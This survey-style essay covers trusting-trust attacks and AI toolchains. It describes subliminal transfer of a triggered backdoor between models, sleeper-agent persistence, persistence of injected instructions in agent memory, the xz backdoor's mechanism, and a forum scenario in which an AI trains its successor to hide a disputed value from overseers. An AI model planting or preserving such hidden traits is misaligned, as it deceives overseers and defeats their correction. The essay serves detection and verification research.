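Unlike a liking for wolves, Thompson's backdoor acted only on particular programs. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a behaviour with a trigger. They trained a teacher to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. The training data for its students contained about 90,000 lists of numbers and the teacher's probabilities for each token, but no names or French.

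The teachers responded in French to 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and the students to 23.5%. Neither group did so for men's names. When the researchers provided the numbers without the probabilities, they needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17%.

This result is the closest to a trusting-trust attack, since neither the trigger nor the behaviour was in the readable data. But the students kept only about a quarter of the teachers' rate. If each later generation also kept a quarter, the rate would be about 6% in the next generation and 1.4% in the one after. The experiment covered only one generation, so the real decline could be faster or slower. The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

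Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not that it happens in commercial training. They also tested transfer between different models. A Nemotron student that learned from a Qwen teacher good at counting letters scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. A Qwen student's score had risen from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported that some backdoors planted in language models persisted through standard safety training. A backdoor could therefore last for several versions if a developer builds each version by fine-tuning the last. A successor that starts from new weights can inherit a backdoor only through its data, its code or the grading of its answers.

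### Comparisons with Thompson's attack

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier call the security problems of AI agents Thompson's attack "all over again". Their main concern is what an agent stores while it works. If an attacker's instruction gets into a conversation, a summary of that conversation may repeat it, and the agent may act on it later. The instruction persists much as Thompson's attack does, but it is less hidden because people can read the stored text. Raghavan and Schneier also write that fine-tuning preserves backdoors, but they present no data. Their claim holds in some cases but is too strong as a general rule.

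Semgrep, a company that sells security tools, asks in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* how anyone would recognise behaviour that a model inherited from something earlier in its lineage. A forum post, *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, draws on Thompson's attack to argue for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This would be equivalent to reading a compiler's machine code.

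Other forum writers have imagined an AI system that designs its own successor. People object to one of the system's values and tell it to correct that value in the successor. The system could instead adjust the training so that the successor hides the value and trains later versions to hide it too. Hatta's proposed log of self-modifications would record the adjustment, but someone would still have to recognise its purpose.

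Such a system would need a reliable way to make the trait last. This is a better objection than the ones readers raised, which were that the system might rebuild itself from scratch to get rid of hidden flaws, or would have no reason to spend effort on deception. Those are unconvincing because they rely on guesses about what the system would want. Thompson's compiler had a reliable way to preserve its trait, but in the experiments with numbers, traits weakened within one generation. A system that also wrote the training code would have more options, though people could read that code.

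### Training a successor with another teacher

The nearest equivalent of diverse double-compiling would be to generate the training text with a second, independent teacher model, train a successor on it by the same recipe, and compare that successor with the suspect model.

The weights would not match, even with arithmetic as repeatable as Open-1B's. Wheeler's test works because the source determines what every correct compiler must output. A training recipe does not determine which words a teacher model writes, so the two lines of models would stay different however many generations the tester trained. A mismatch would therefore not be evidence of tampering.

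Comparing behaviour could still reveal a large difference in something the tester thought to check. Suppose the suspect model answers in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and the other successor never does. The chance that the suspect answers all of 20 such prompts in English is 0.765²⁰, or about 0.5%. Women's names are common in ordinary prompts, so this backdoor would be fairly easy to catch, but random prompts would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. To detect a mere preference, the tester would have to train several successors with each teacher, to separate the teacher's influence from the usual variation between runs.

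An independent teacher may be hard to find, since Qwen3 models were used to help make both Olmo 3 and Nvidia's models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that could help. It checks whether one model derives from another by testing if their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. The test was designed for fine-tuned and similarly adapted models, so it might not detect that one teacher was only trained on text the other generated.

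A cheaper test would train different student models on the same suspect text, only some of them starting from the teacher's starting weights. If a trait appeared only in the students that shared those weights, the text probably transmitted it subliminally. A trait that the text taught openly should appear in the other students too.

### Starting again from human-made data

Developers could avoid earlier models by using only human-made data and human-written code. This is like building a compiler from a readable seed. However, people can also plant a backdoor, possibly by adding only a few documents to the training data.

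Such data is becoming harder to collect. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) note in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that the internet contains more and more AI-generated text. Nvidia's newest collection of public code runs to September 2025 and probably includes code that models wrote. The safest choice would be text from before chatbots became common, such as the Pile, the 2020 collection used to train the Pythia models, though a model trained on it would lack information about later events and software.

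The cost in capability is hard to estimate. Nvidia took partly trained models, continued training them with and without certain new data, and compared the scores:

| Data added | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions based on Wikipedia | Short factual questions | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| Legal collections | Legal tasks | 64.6 | 74.7 |
| Questions modelled on public test sets | Difficult science questions | 30.8 | 41.9 |
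| The same | Programming | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| The same | Mathematics | 87.6 | 87.9 |

Some of these gains may come from practice with the test format, or from the human-written regulations in the legal collections. But the models had already learned from other model-written text, so removing all of it could lower performance by more than these gains. The biggest loss would probably be in long tasks with tools, for which Nvidia relied on hundreds of thousands of recordings of other models doing such tasks. People could record themselves instead, at much greater expense. Reinforcement learning would still be possible wherever an ordinary program can score the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming.

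Developers might recover some of the loss in stages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* concludes that rephrasing text well doesn't always require a model with more than 10 billion weights. A small model trained only on human-made text could therefore rephrase training text for a larger one, which could then write exercises for the next. Each compiler in live-bootstrap similarly builds a more capable one. Every model in the chain would need its own training run, and the early ones would be much weaker teacher models than Qwen3 or DeepSeek.

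## Why a successful rebuild does not show understanding

A person could repeat a chain of training runs, or build GCC from a few hundred bytes, without being able to explain a line of the source. They would only have to start a script, wait, and compare a checksum with a published one. Debian uses rebuilderd to do this automatically, and the files would match even if nobody had ever read their source. A match is therefore evidence only about the process that turned the source into a binary, not about what the people involved know.

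This would matter less if someone else could be relied on to understand the source. Nobody who reviewed xz or OpenSSL understood enough of the code to stop a serious fault from reaching users.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression program, and many other programs use its library, liblzma. On 29 March 2024 Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained malicious code. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the first of these to late February, so the code had been public for about a month.

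Most of the XZ Utils backdoor's code was in the public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. Damaged files are useful for testing a compression library, but no test in version 5.6.0 used these two. The release archive, the packaged copy that distributions build from, also had a line in one build file that was not in the repository. During a build, this line started a script hidden in the test files. The script added the backdoor to liblzma only if the build was for Linux on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, used GCC and the GNU linker, and was part of making a Debian or RPM package.

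The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with another library that does. When someone logged in with a cryptographic key, the backdoor ran first.

| Check | What it would have found |
|---|---|
| Reading the repository | Two binary files that no test used, but not the line that activated them |
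| Comparing the archive with the repository | The extra line, among other differences in the build files |
| Building from the repository instead of the archive | No backdoor in the result |
| Checking the archive's signature | Nothing, because the attacker could sign releases |
| Rebuilding Debian's package | Nothing, because the rebuilder uses the same archive and the same kind of build |
| Compiling the archive by hand | Nothing, because the script stays inactive outside a package build |
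| Testing or bootstrapping the compiler | Nothing, because the compiler was clean |

Anthony Liguori replied to Freund's message that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, and the row on signatures is based on that reply.

None of these checks exposed the backdoor. Freund noticed that logins on his Debian machine used a lot of processor time, and that valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the cause to xz itself. Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher, and he hadn't worked on xz. But he knew roughly how long a login should take, so the delay gave him a reason to investigate that comparing checksums would not have.

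### Debian's predictable keys

Debian's own developers accidentally introduced a fault in how their version of OpenSSL, the encryption library, produced random numbers. The Debian security advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) announced on 13 May 2008 that Luciano Bello had found the fault. The advisory, which Mondoo reproduces, told users to replace every key they had generated on Debian using OpenSSL version 0.9.8c-1 or later. Debian had released that version in September 2006, about 20 months earlier.

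A developer had removed code that valgrind flagged for apparently using memory the program hadn't set. The same code also mixed in nearly all the unpredictable data used to generate keys. After the change, the only thing that varied was the process ID, the number Linux gives each running program, which was normally at most 32,768. For any one type of key and machine, an attacker could therefore generate all the possible keys in advance and try each one.

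The change was in Debian's published source the whole time, so a faithful rebuild would have reproduced it. A user who made two keys in a row would still have got two different ones. Valgrind's warnings led Freund to a backdoor. Debian's developer understood the warning from Valgrind, but responded by removing code that users depended on, without knowing what it was for.

### What a programmer knows beyond the text

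The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had described this kind of knowledge two decades earlier, in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is what the programmers come to know, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

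According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that others can't do from its documents. They can explain how each part relates to the world outside the computer, including what the program leaves out. They can say why each part is the way it is, which Debian's developer couldn't do. And they can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, so they can fit a change into the existing design.

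His main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group had to extend for a slightly larger language and a different computer. The second group had the annotated source, extensive design notes and the first group's advice. Even so, it several times proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without their help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless. A rebuilder could have reproduced each version exactly.

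Naur says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people still use the program. He considers it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone. But he writes that reviving a program is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original, which suggests that he rules out a full recovery but still allows for a useful one. He adds that people will rarely need to revive an entirely dead program, because new programmers usually know some of what the old team knew. He advises discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

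Donald Knuth, who wrote the typesetting program TeX, disagreed. Miller's *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* quotes him calling Naur's claim unproved and saying that better documentation can convey everything people need to maintain and modify a program. TeX is good evidence for this. *The Errors of TeX* (Knuth, 1989) mentions hundreds of implementations, which people checked with a test file he had deliberately made hard. Even so, beside one passage of the program that decides where to break lines, he warned readers to "think thrice" before changing it. He had found most of its conditions only with great difficulty.

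Miller defends Naur by arguing that a theory is partly an ability, like juggling, and that no text can contain an ability. This is true, but someone can still learn to juggle by reading a book and practising. Miller's argument therefore leaves open the more important question of whether programmers can acquire the theory by reading the documents and experimenting with the program.

Cox understood Thompson's backdoor well enough to adapt it to a modern Go compiler, which is the kind of change Naur says a person with a program's theory can make. But the code was short, and Cox had Thompson's lecture to guide him. Camlboot's developers also succeeded, but they had a working OCaml compiler to test against. Attempts to bootstrap GHC have been less successful, even though its source is public and many people use it. Naur was probably too pessimistic about small programs and programs that people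 can test against a working copy. His argument is stronger for a large program whose design choices nobody recorded.

### Experiments with AI assistance

In Naur's examples, somebody had the theory at the start, but if an AI system writes the code, the people responsible for it may never acquire one. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this on a small scale in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in work connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help. It tested finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code.

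According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if AI had no effect. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so its exact size is slightly unclear. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. But everyone in that group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

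The biggest gap was on questions about finding faults. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think dealing with those errors taught people how the library works. This is plausible, but they hadn't planned to compare the groups by type of question.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. The four who left all the code to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two people who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) rightly treats only the overall difference as an effect of AI and the differences between these groups as descriptive. Perhaps people who were already keener to learn asked better questions.

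The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates performance during a task from learning that survives a delay and a change of conditions, and this quiz couldn't test whether learning survived a delay. InfoQ (2026) also reports writer Tom Smykowski's objection that the result concerns learning something new, not programming in general. But learning something new is most of the job for people who take over unfamiliar code. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that do the whole task, but they didn't test any.

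Evidence from outside programming is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could ask an AI for help. Scores rose by 1.95 for people without AI and by 1.32 for those with cheap AI help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

No one in these experiments reviewed a large AI-written program, and the experiments did not measure how much such code a person can check in a day. The results make it likely that people who supervise AI-written code will understand it less well than people who write the code themselves, but they don't show how many faults a reviewer would miss.

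### Building a chain instead of running one

Writing a bootstrap chain takes more understanding than running one. The developers of Camlboot and mrustc had to know which of the standard compilers' checks they could safely leave out, while someone who repeats their work needs only the scripts. Having people write part of such a chain themselves, without help from AI, would therefore be a more informative test of whether they understand a toolchain than having them run a finished one.

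Even this would be evidence of only some kinds of understanding. Camlboot's developers could have written it without knowing how OCaml's type checker works. mrustc leaves most optimisation to GCC, so it is no evidence that anyone understands rustc's optimiser.

One more direct test is to ask people what a proposed change would do before anyone tries it. For instance, a tester could show them the code that Debian's developer removed and ask what would happen to users' keys without it. Someone who guessed on 20 yes-or-no questions about such changes would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

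Another test is to plant faults and have people find and repair them. Suppose a tester hides ten faults in a program, and reviewers find eight of them along with twelve that the tester didn't plant. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers catch about 80% of each, so the program had about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 unplanted faults and about three remain. The 80% rate would be far too optimistic for something like the xz backdoor, because the attacker worked hard to make it less noticeable than an ordinary mistake.

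People could also write a second version of a component from its specification, without looking at the existing source, and compare the outputs of the two versions on many inputs. Where the outputs differ, they would have to work out which version is wrong and why. This takes a lot of work and requires a good specification.

### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof can cover every input to a program, while tests cover only some. A program called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof. For CompCert, a C compiler, the theorem is roughly that if compilation succeeds and the source program does nothing the C standard leaves undefined, the assembly code behaves as the source specifies. People can rely on this without understanding the compiler's code, but they do need to understand the theorem.

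Proving a compiler's source correct doesn't settle which compiler to build it with. CakeML, a compiler for a language of the ML family, avoids this problem. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function in the HOL4 proof assistant and proved it correct there. They then used HOL4 to work out what the compiler produces when it compiles its own code, as *Computational Logic* (2017) explains. The resulting binary comes with a proof, and no other compiler translated it. If the proof is sound, this binary can't contain Thompson's backdoor, because the backdoor would make the compiled `login` program do something its source doesn't specify.

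Readers still have to trust the proof assistant HOL4, which is itself an ML program. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that CakeML couldn't compile HOL4 because it supported too little of ML. Another ML compiler therefore had to build HOL4, and a backdoor in that compiler could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem. Even compiling HOL4 with CakeML wouldn't remove the problem entirely. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) notes that a fault in a proof assistant might allow a false proof that the assistant has no faults.

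The definitions in the theorem can also be wrong. CakeML compiles for six types of processor, according to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), and its proof relies on mathematical models of them. If a model doesn't match the real chip, the proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't guarantee that compiled programs will behave correctly on the chip. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines similar loopholes in CompCert, including how it models C and assembly language and how it calls outside programs.

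This leaves people with less to read, but they have to read it very carefully. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof assistant will confirm this. The reader has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Knuth wrote that he makes mistakes in stating the conditions for correctness just as he does in programming. Someone could have proved that the random number generator in Debian's OpenSSL always returns as many bytes as a program requests. The theorem would have been true before and after the faulty change, because it doesn't require the bytes to be unpredictable.

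## What these tests could show about an AI-built machine learning toolchain

Two projects from early 2026 used tests, instead of formal proofs or human review, to check AI-written code. Researchers at Nvidia had AI agents write VibeTensor, a deep learning framework modelled on PyTorch, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler. Neither is a complete toolchain, and Claude's compiler can't compile VibeTensor's core, which is in C++, because it translates only C.

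Both laboratories say AI wrote practically all of the code. Anthropic says in the compiler's public repository, *CCC*, that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the code and documentation except one paragraph. NVlabs says in the framework's repository, *VibeTensor*, that AI agents generated everything in it, although it also includes copies of four existing libraries. These claims each cover a single project, so they don't show how much of the software behind commercial models AI wrote.

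### VibeTensor

*VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes about two months of work in which agents proposed changes, ran builds and tests, and kept the changes that passed. People set the requirements and priorities but didn't review individual changes or run the validation commands. The agents reviewed one another's code instead.

| Part | What it does | Non-blank lines |
|---|---|---|
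| Core, in C++ and CUDA | Stores arrays of numbers, computes gradients and manages GPU memory | 63,543 |
| Plugins | Add optional operations, such as adding up results from several GPUs | 17,500 |
| Python layer | Offers commands similar to PyTorch's | 9,016 |
| JavaScript layer | Offers an experimental alternative to Python | 2,010 |
| GPU kernels | Provide fast routines for operations such as attention | 55,882 |
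| Tests | Check the parts above | 53,955 |

The agents wrote the tests as well as the code, so both could contain the same misunderstanding. They also compared some operations with PyTorch's, which is better evidence because PyTorch existed before they started.

The finished framework trained three small models: one reversed sequences, one classified small images and one imitated Shakespeare. The models improved much as they did under PyTorch, but training took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long. Some kernels were faster than PyTorch's. The attention kernel ran 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's in one configuration, but 0.67 times as fast in another.

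Xu and colleagues blame part of the slowness on what they call the "Frankenstein" effect, in which individually reasonable parts work badly together. For example, VibeTensor lets only one thread compute gradients at a time. This prevents some errors, but it leaves fast GPU kernels waiting for work.

Other faults appeared only after many training steps. In one case, training went wrong because the program reused GPU memory without clearing it, so old values got into the gradients. A test that ran the operation once would have passed. The agents fixed the fault and added a longer test. The researchers warn that subtle errors and security problems may remain, and advise against using VibeTensor in production.

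### Claude's C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. He spent most of his own effort on the tests.

Those tests relied heavily on GCC. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in one of the files that Claude's compiler had compiled. This let different agents work on different files.

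Carlini claims the compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's. But on Intel and AMD processors, it called GCC to compile the 16-bit code that runs first when the machine starts. Its own assembler and linker were still unreliable, so his demonstration used GCC's.

An outside test published days later, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), failed to build the kernel. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, while GCC handled the assembly files and the 16-bit code. Linking then failed with 40,784 errors because the compiled files contained faulty references to one another. The tester had switched on GCC's help for the 16-bit code but apparently not the option to use GCC's assembler, which may explain why Anthropic's build worked and this one didn't. The test neither confirmed nor disproved Anthropic's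 claim.

The compiler did better on the database program SQLite, which returned correct results for every query. However, a benchmark that took about 10 seconds with SQLite compiled by GCC without optimisation took more than two hours with SQLite compiled by Claude's compiler, nearly all of it on one query.

Small test programs made Claude's C Compiler look more reliable than it was. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) found that the two compilers gave identical results on programs that tested memory layout, function calls and floating-point arithmetic. But when other people tried Claude's compiler on randomly generated programs, it miscompiled 14 of 101 from one generator and 5 of 101 from another.

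Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote both generators, then used them to look for more faults. Each time he found one, he reduced the program that triggered it to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair the compiler. In one case, when the compiler worked out some conditions in advance, it assumed that converting a number to a smaller type never changes it. But converting 300 to an eight-bit integer, which keeps only the last eight bits, gives 44.

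After 11 repairs, about 200,000 random programs from each generator revealed no further errors. This makes it 95% likely that the compiler gets fewer than about 1.5 in 100,000 such programs wrong. This estimate doesn't cover parts of C that the generators never use.

### VibeTensor layer by layer

The table applies the methods described earlier to what someone needs in order to build VibeTensor and train a model with it.

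| Layer | Can people build it from a small seed? | Would a rebuild match? | Have people read the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ compiler, if it is GCC | Known: yes, up to version 13.1 | Known: yes, for the builds that StageX publishes | Known: people wrote it. Unknown: whether anyone has checked it all for backdoors |
| Nvidia's CUDA compiler and ptxas | Known: no, because the source is closed | Known: outsiders can't test this | Known: outsiders can't read it |
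| VibeTensor's own code | Known: not without Nvidia's tools | Unknown | Known: not every change during development. Unknown: whether anyone has since |
| GPU driver and firmware | Known: no, apart from the open kernel module | Known: outsiders can't test the closed parts | Known: outsiders can't read the closed parts |
| A model trained with VibeTensor | Known: not without the closed layers above | Unknown | Known: nobody can read the weights |

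The build also needs Python and the build tool CMake. Both are open-source programs written mainly in C and C++, so a chain that builds GCC can probably build them too.

It is unknown whether VibeTensor's binaries would match, partly because Nvidia hasn't published any, so a rebuilder could only compare separate builds with each other. The instructions also don't fully specify the environment. They allow GCC or Clang without giving an exact version, and the recommended commands first upgrade several Python tools to the newest version available that day. They also specify a debug build, which normally records directory names. Two people's first builds would therefore probably produce different files, because of ordinary problems that Debian's developers know how to fix.

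The closed parts are a more serious obstacle. VibeTensor's build requires CUDA even for CPU-only use, so a tester would have to change the build files to check the rest of the code without Nvidia's tools.

Xu and colleagues compared training curves, which is a loose test of functional equivalence. They don't report whether two training runs produce the same weights.

Another project, Helix, starts from a seed and builds a compiler that can target GPUs. *Nine rungs from 299 bytes to a compiler* describes the chain, which uses stage0's tools as far as M2-Planet. M2-Planet builds a small C program, which then builds a compiler written in Helix's own language. That compiler generates PTX, so the user still needs Nvidia's closed-source ptxas to turn the PTX into GPU machine code. The project reports that it has trained a small two-layer model this way, with results within 0.0009% of a separate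 calculation.

It isn't clear how much of Helix was written by AI. If Helix's results hold up, an AI-written GPU compiler could be bootstrapped in the same way. But Helix reports these results itself, and acknowledges that no one independent of the developer has repeated the build yet.

### An AI-written compiler as the second compiler

Diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler that is independent of the suspect one. One of Wheeler's suggestions is to write a new compiler after the suspect one has been published. Claude's compiler cost $20,000 and took two weeks, so a tester could now afford to do this.

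Suppose the tester suspects GCC. Claude's compiler doesn't look very independent of it. The agents that wrote it had learned from existing compilers during training, though Carlini calls it a clean-room implementation because they had no internet access. After studying the code, Lattner concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of GCC and LLVM into Rust. LLVM is the software underneath Clang, which Lattner helped to create. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found no matches for a selection of the compiler's comments, but translated code could easily have new comments.

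This matters less than it might seem for Thompson's attack, because a backdoor that exists only in GCC's binary isn't in the source code that Claude learned from. Using GCC in Carlini's tests probably wouldn't transmit the backdoor either, because the agents learned from those tests whether a program worked, not which machine code to write.

Training on GCC's source could still have given Claude's compiler some of GCC's ordinary mistakes, which the test would miss. The known faults in Claude's compiler don't suggest this. Regehr describes them as basic errors in interpreting C, and he doesn't think his group ever found errors of that kind in GCC.

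The tools used to build the second compiler are a more direct danger. A tampered rustc could insert a backdoor when it compiles Claude's Rust code. The tester could build rustc through mrustc, but that requires GCC, the compiler under suspicion. For this step, the tester could replace the suspect GCC binary with a GCC built from a readable seed.

Claude's compiler must also be able to compile the suspect's source. It can't compile a current GCC, which is written in C++. Anthropic reports that it can compile tcc, so a tester could repeat Wheeler's first trial with Claude's compiler in place of GCC. Errors in Claude's compiler would mostly cause false alarms.

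The argument for independence is much weaker if AI also wrote the suspect compiler, even if a different model wrote it, because the two models may have learned from the same code or from each other's output. Adding more compilers doesn't necessarily help. *rust-gcc*, which its developer intends as a replacement for GCC in a set of Nix packages, is based on Claude's compiler, so a tester who used both would have only one independent check. A compiler that people wrote before AI coding tools existed would be a better check on an AI-written one.

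### Matching, rebuilding and replacing

If Nvidia published VibeTensor binaries and five rebuilders all produced the same files, people might conclude that the binaries come from the AI's source code, that humans can rebuild the framework without AI, or that humans could write a similar framework themselves. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

| Result | What bears on it | Evidence so far |
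|---|---|---|
| The binaries follow from the AI's sources | Reproducible builds, bootstrappable builds and diverse double-compiling | None for VibeTensor or Claude's compiler, which have no published releases; unconfirmed matches for Helix |
| Humans can rebuild from those sources | People repeating the build on a clean machine without AI help | Outsiders have built and used Claude's compiler, but one couldn't produce a working Linux kernel with it; unknown for VibeTensor |
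| Humans can write an equivalent without those sources | People writing a replacement and comparing what the two can do | GCC and PyTorch already do the same jobs better; unknown for AI-built software with no earlier human-made version |

The rebuilders' match would be good evidence for the first result, though it would not rule out tampering in the tools they all used. It would support the second only if people had installed the tools, fixed the errors and run the build themselves, because a rebuild that an AI agent sets up and repairs shows only that the agent can do it.

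The third result doesn't follow from a match, but it is the best supported for these two projects because people made PyTorch and GCC first. VibeTensor and Claude's compiler are slower imitations of them, and losing both would hardly matter to anyone who needs to train a model or compile C.

This reassurance depends on the human-made versions. *Running Code in a Programming Language Nobody Knows* (2026) describes a compiler that had no human-made version. The writer gave an AI tool a sample program in a new language called Nucleus, along with the program's output, and told the tool to write a compiler. The writer says nobody knew the language when its compiler bootstrapped. People could perhaps repeat that build exactly, but they would have to work out the language's rules from the AI's code before they could write an equivalent compiler.

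A machine learning toolchain could gradually reach the same position. Agents might begin by imitating PyTorch, then change the design so many times that PyTorch was no longer a guide to it. Old human-written versions would still run, but might not support new chips or models. People would then need to understand the AI's design or make their own. The experiments on learning with AI assistance suggest that supervising agents is poor preparation for either.

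### Reasons to run the tests

Rebuilding a toolchain takes less time than reading its code. Claude's compiler took 17.5 seconds to build from source on one reviewer's computer, and Helix says its whole chain takes about a minute without a GPU. Once people have set up a rebuild test, they can repeat it after every change, including those agents make overnight.

It can also reveal dependencies that nobody mentioned. Soon after Anthropic released its compiler, users found that the example program from its instructions failed on newly installed systems because the compiler couldn't find two header files that normally come with another compiler, such as GCC. The *Getting Started* instructions for LCCC, apparently a derivative of Claude's compiler, still include a step to install GCC for these files. Someone whose machine already had the files in the right place might never have noticed the dependency.

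The attempt to link the Linux kernel also suggested that the choice of assembler was an essential part of Anthropic's recipe. People who had to rebuild a toolchain in an emergency would want to know about such gaps beforehand.

The tests don't depend on the AI's account of its work, either. Anthropic warns that the documentation Claude wrote for the compiler may contain false claims, but these wouldn't affect a comparison of checksums. An independent rebuild would expose tampering with a published binary whether an AI system or a human attacker did it.

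### How AI could pass the tests for people

An AI system could also do nearly all the work these tests require. It could remove dates and directory names from a build, write the second compiler, repair a broken bootstrap chain and investigate any mismatch. People would see that every test had passed but might not have learned how to do any of the work.

Regehr's experiment shows how easily this can happen. He doesn't program in Rust, and gave Codex no guidance beyond the short failing programs and two good compilers for comparison. Codex's repairs made the compiler much more reliable, but Regehr doesn't know whether they are good in any sense except that they seem to work. He writes that he doesn't care to try to understand the compiler.

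Helix also used AI for some of the checking. It reports four reviews of the whole code base by ChatGPT, which it presents as a useful outside reviewer because Helix's own work used a different family of model. It also describes repeated rebuilds by "context-isolated" auditors, a phrase that suggests these were separate AI sessions too. The auditors' matching checksums are still evidence about the files, and anyone can repeat the build, but none of these checks requires a person to have understood the compiler.

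Some people have read parts of Claude's compiler. The reviewer in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, who has written several commercial compilers, spent a few hours on it and found it surprisingly well organised. The source included code for a standard optimisation that avoids repeating a calculation, but the machine code from a few tests showed that the compiler wasn't performing it. Someone who only read the source could easily have believed the optimisation worked.

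A full review would take much longer. The reviewer counted about 106,000 lines in the compiler, which the agents wrote in two weeks. At 200 lines an hour, the speed assumed earlier for the bootstrap code, one person would need 530 hours, or about 13 working weeks, to read them. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, this would cost $53,000, more than two and a half times what Carlini paid for the compiler. Reading VibeTensor's nearly 202,000 lines, including its tests, would take about 25 weeks.

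The current projects are still short enough for a small team to read. The speed of change is a bigger problem than the size. If agents produced a new compiler of this length every two weeks, seven people could just keep up, provided they did nothing else and understood everything the first time. By the time one person had read the first compiler, the agents would have replaced it six times.
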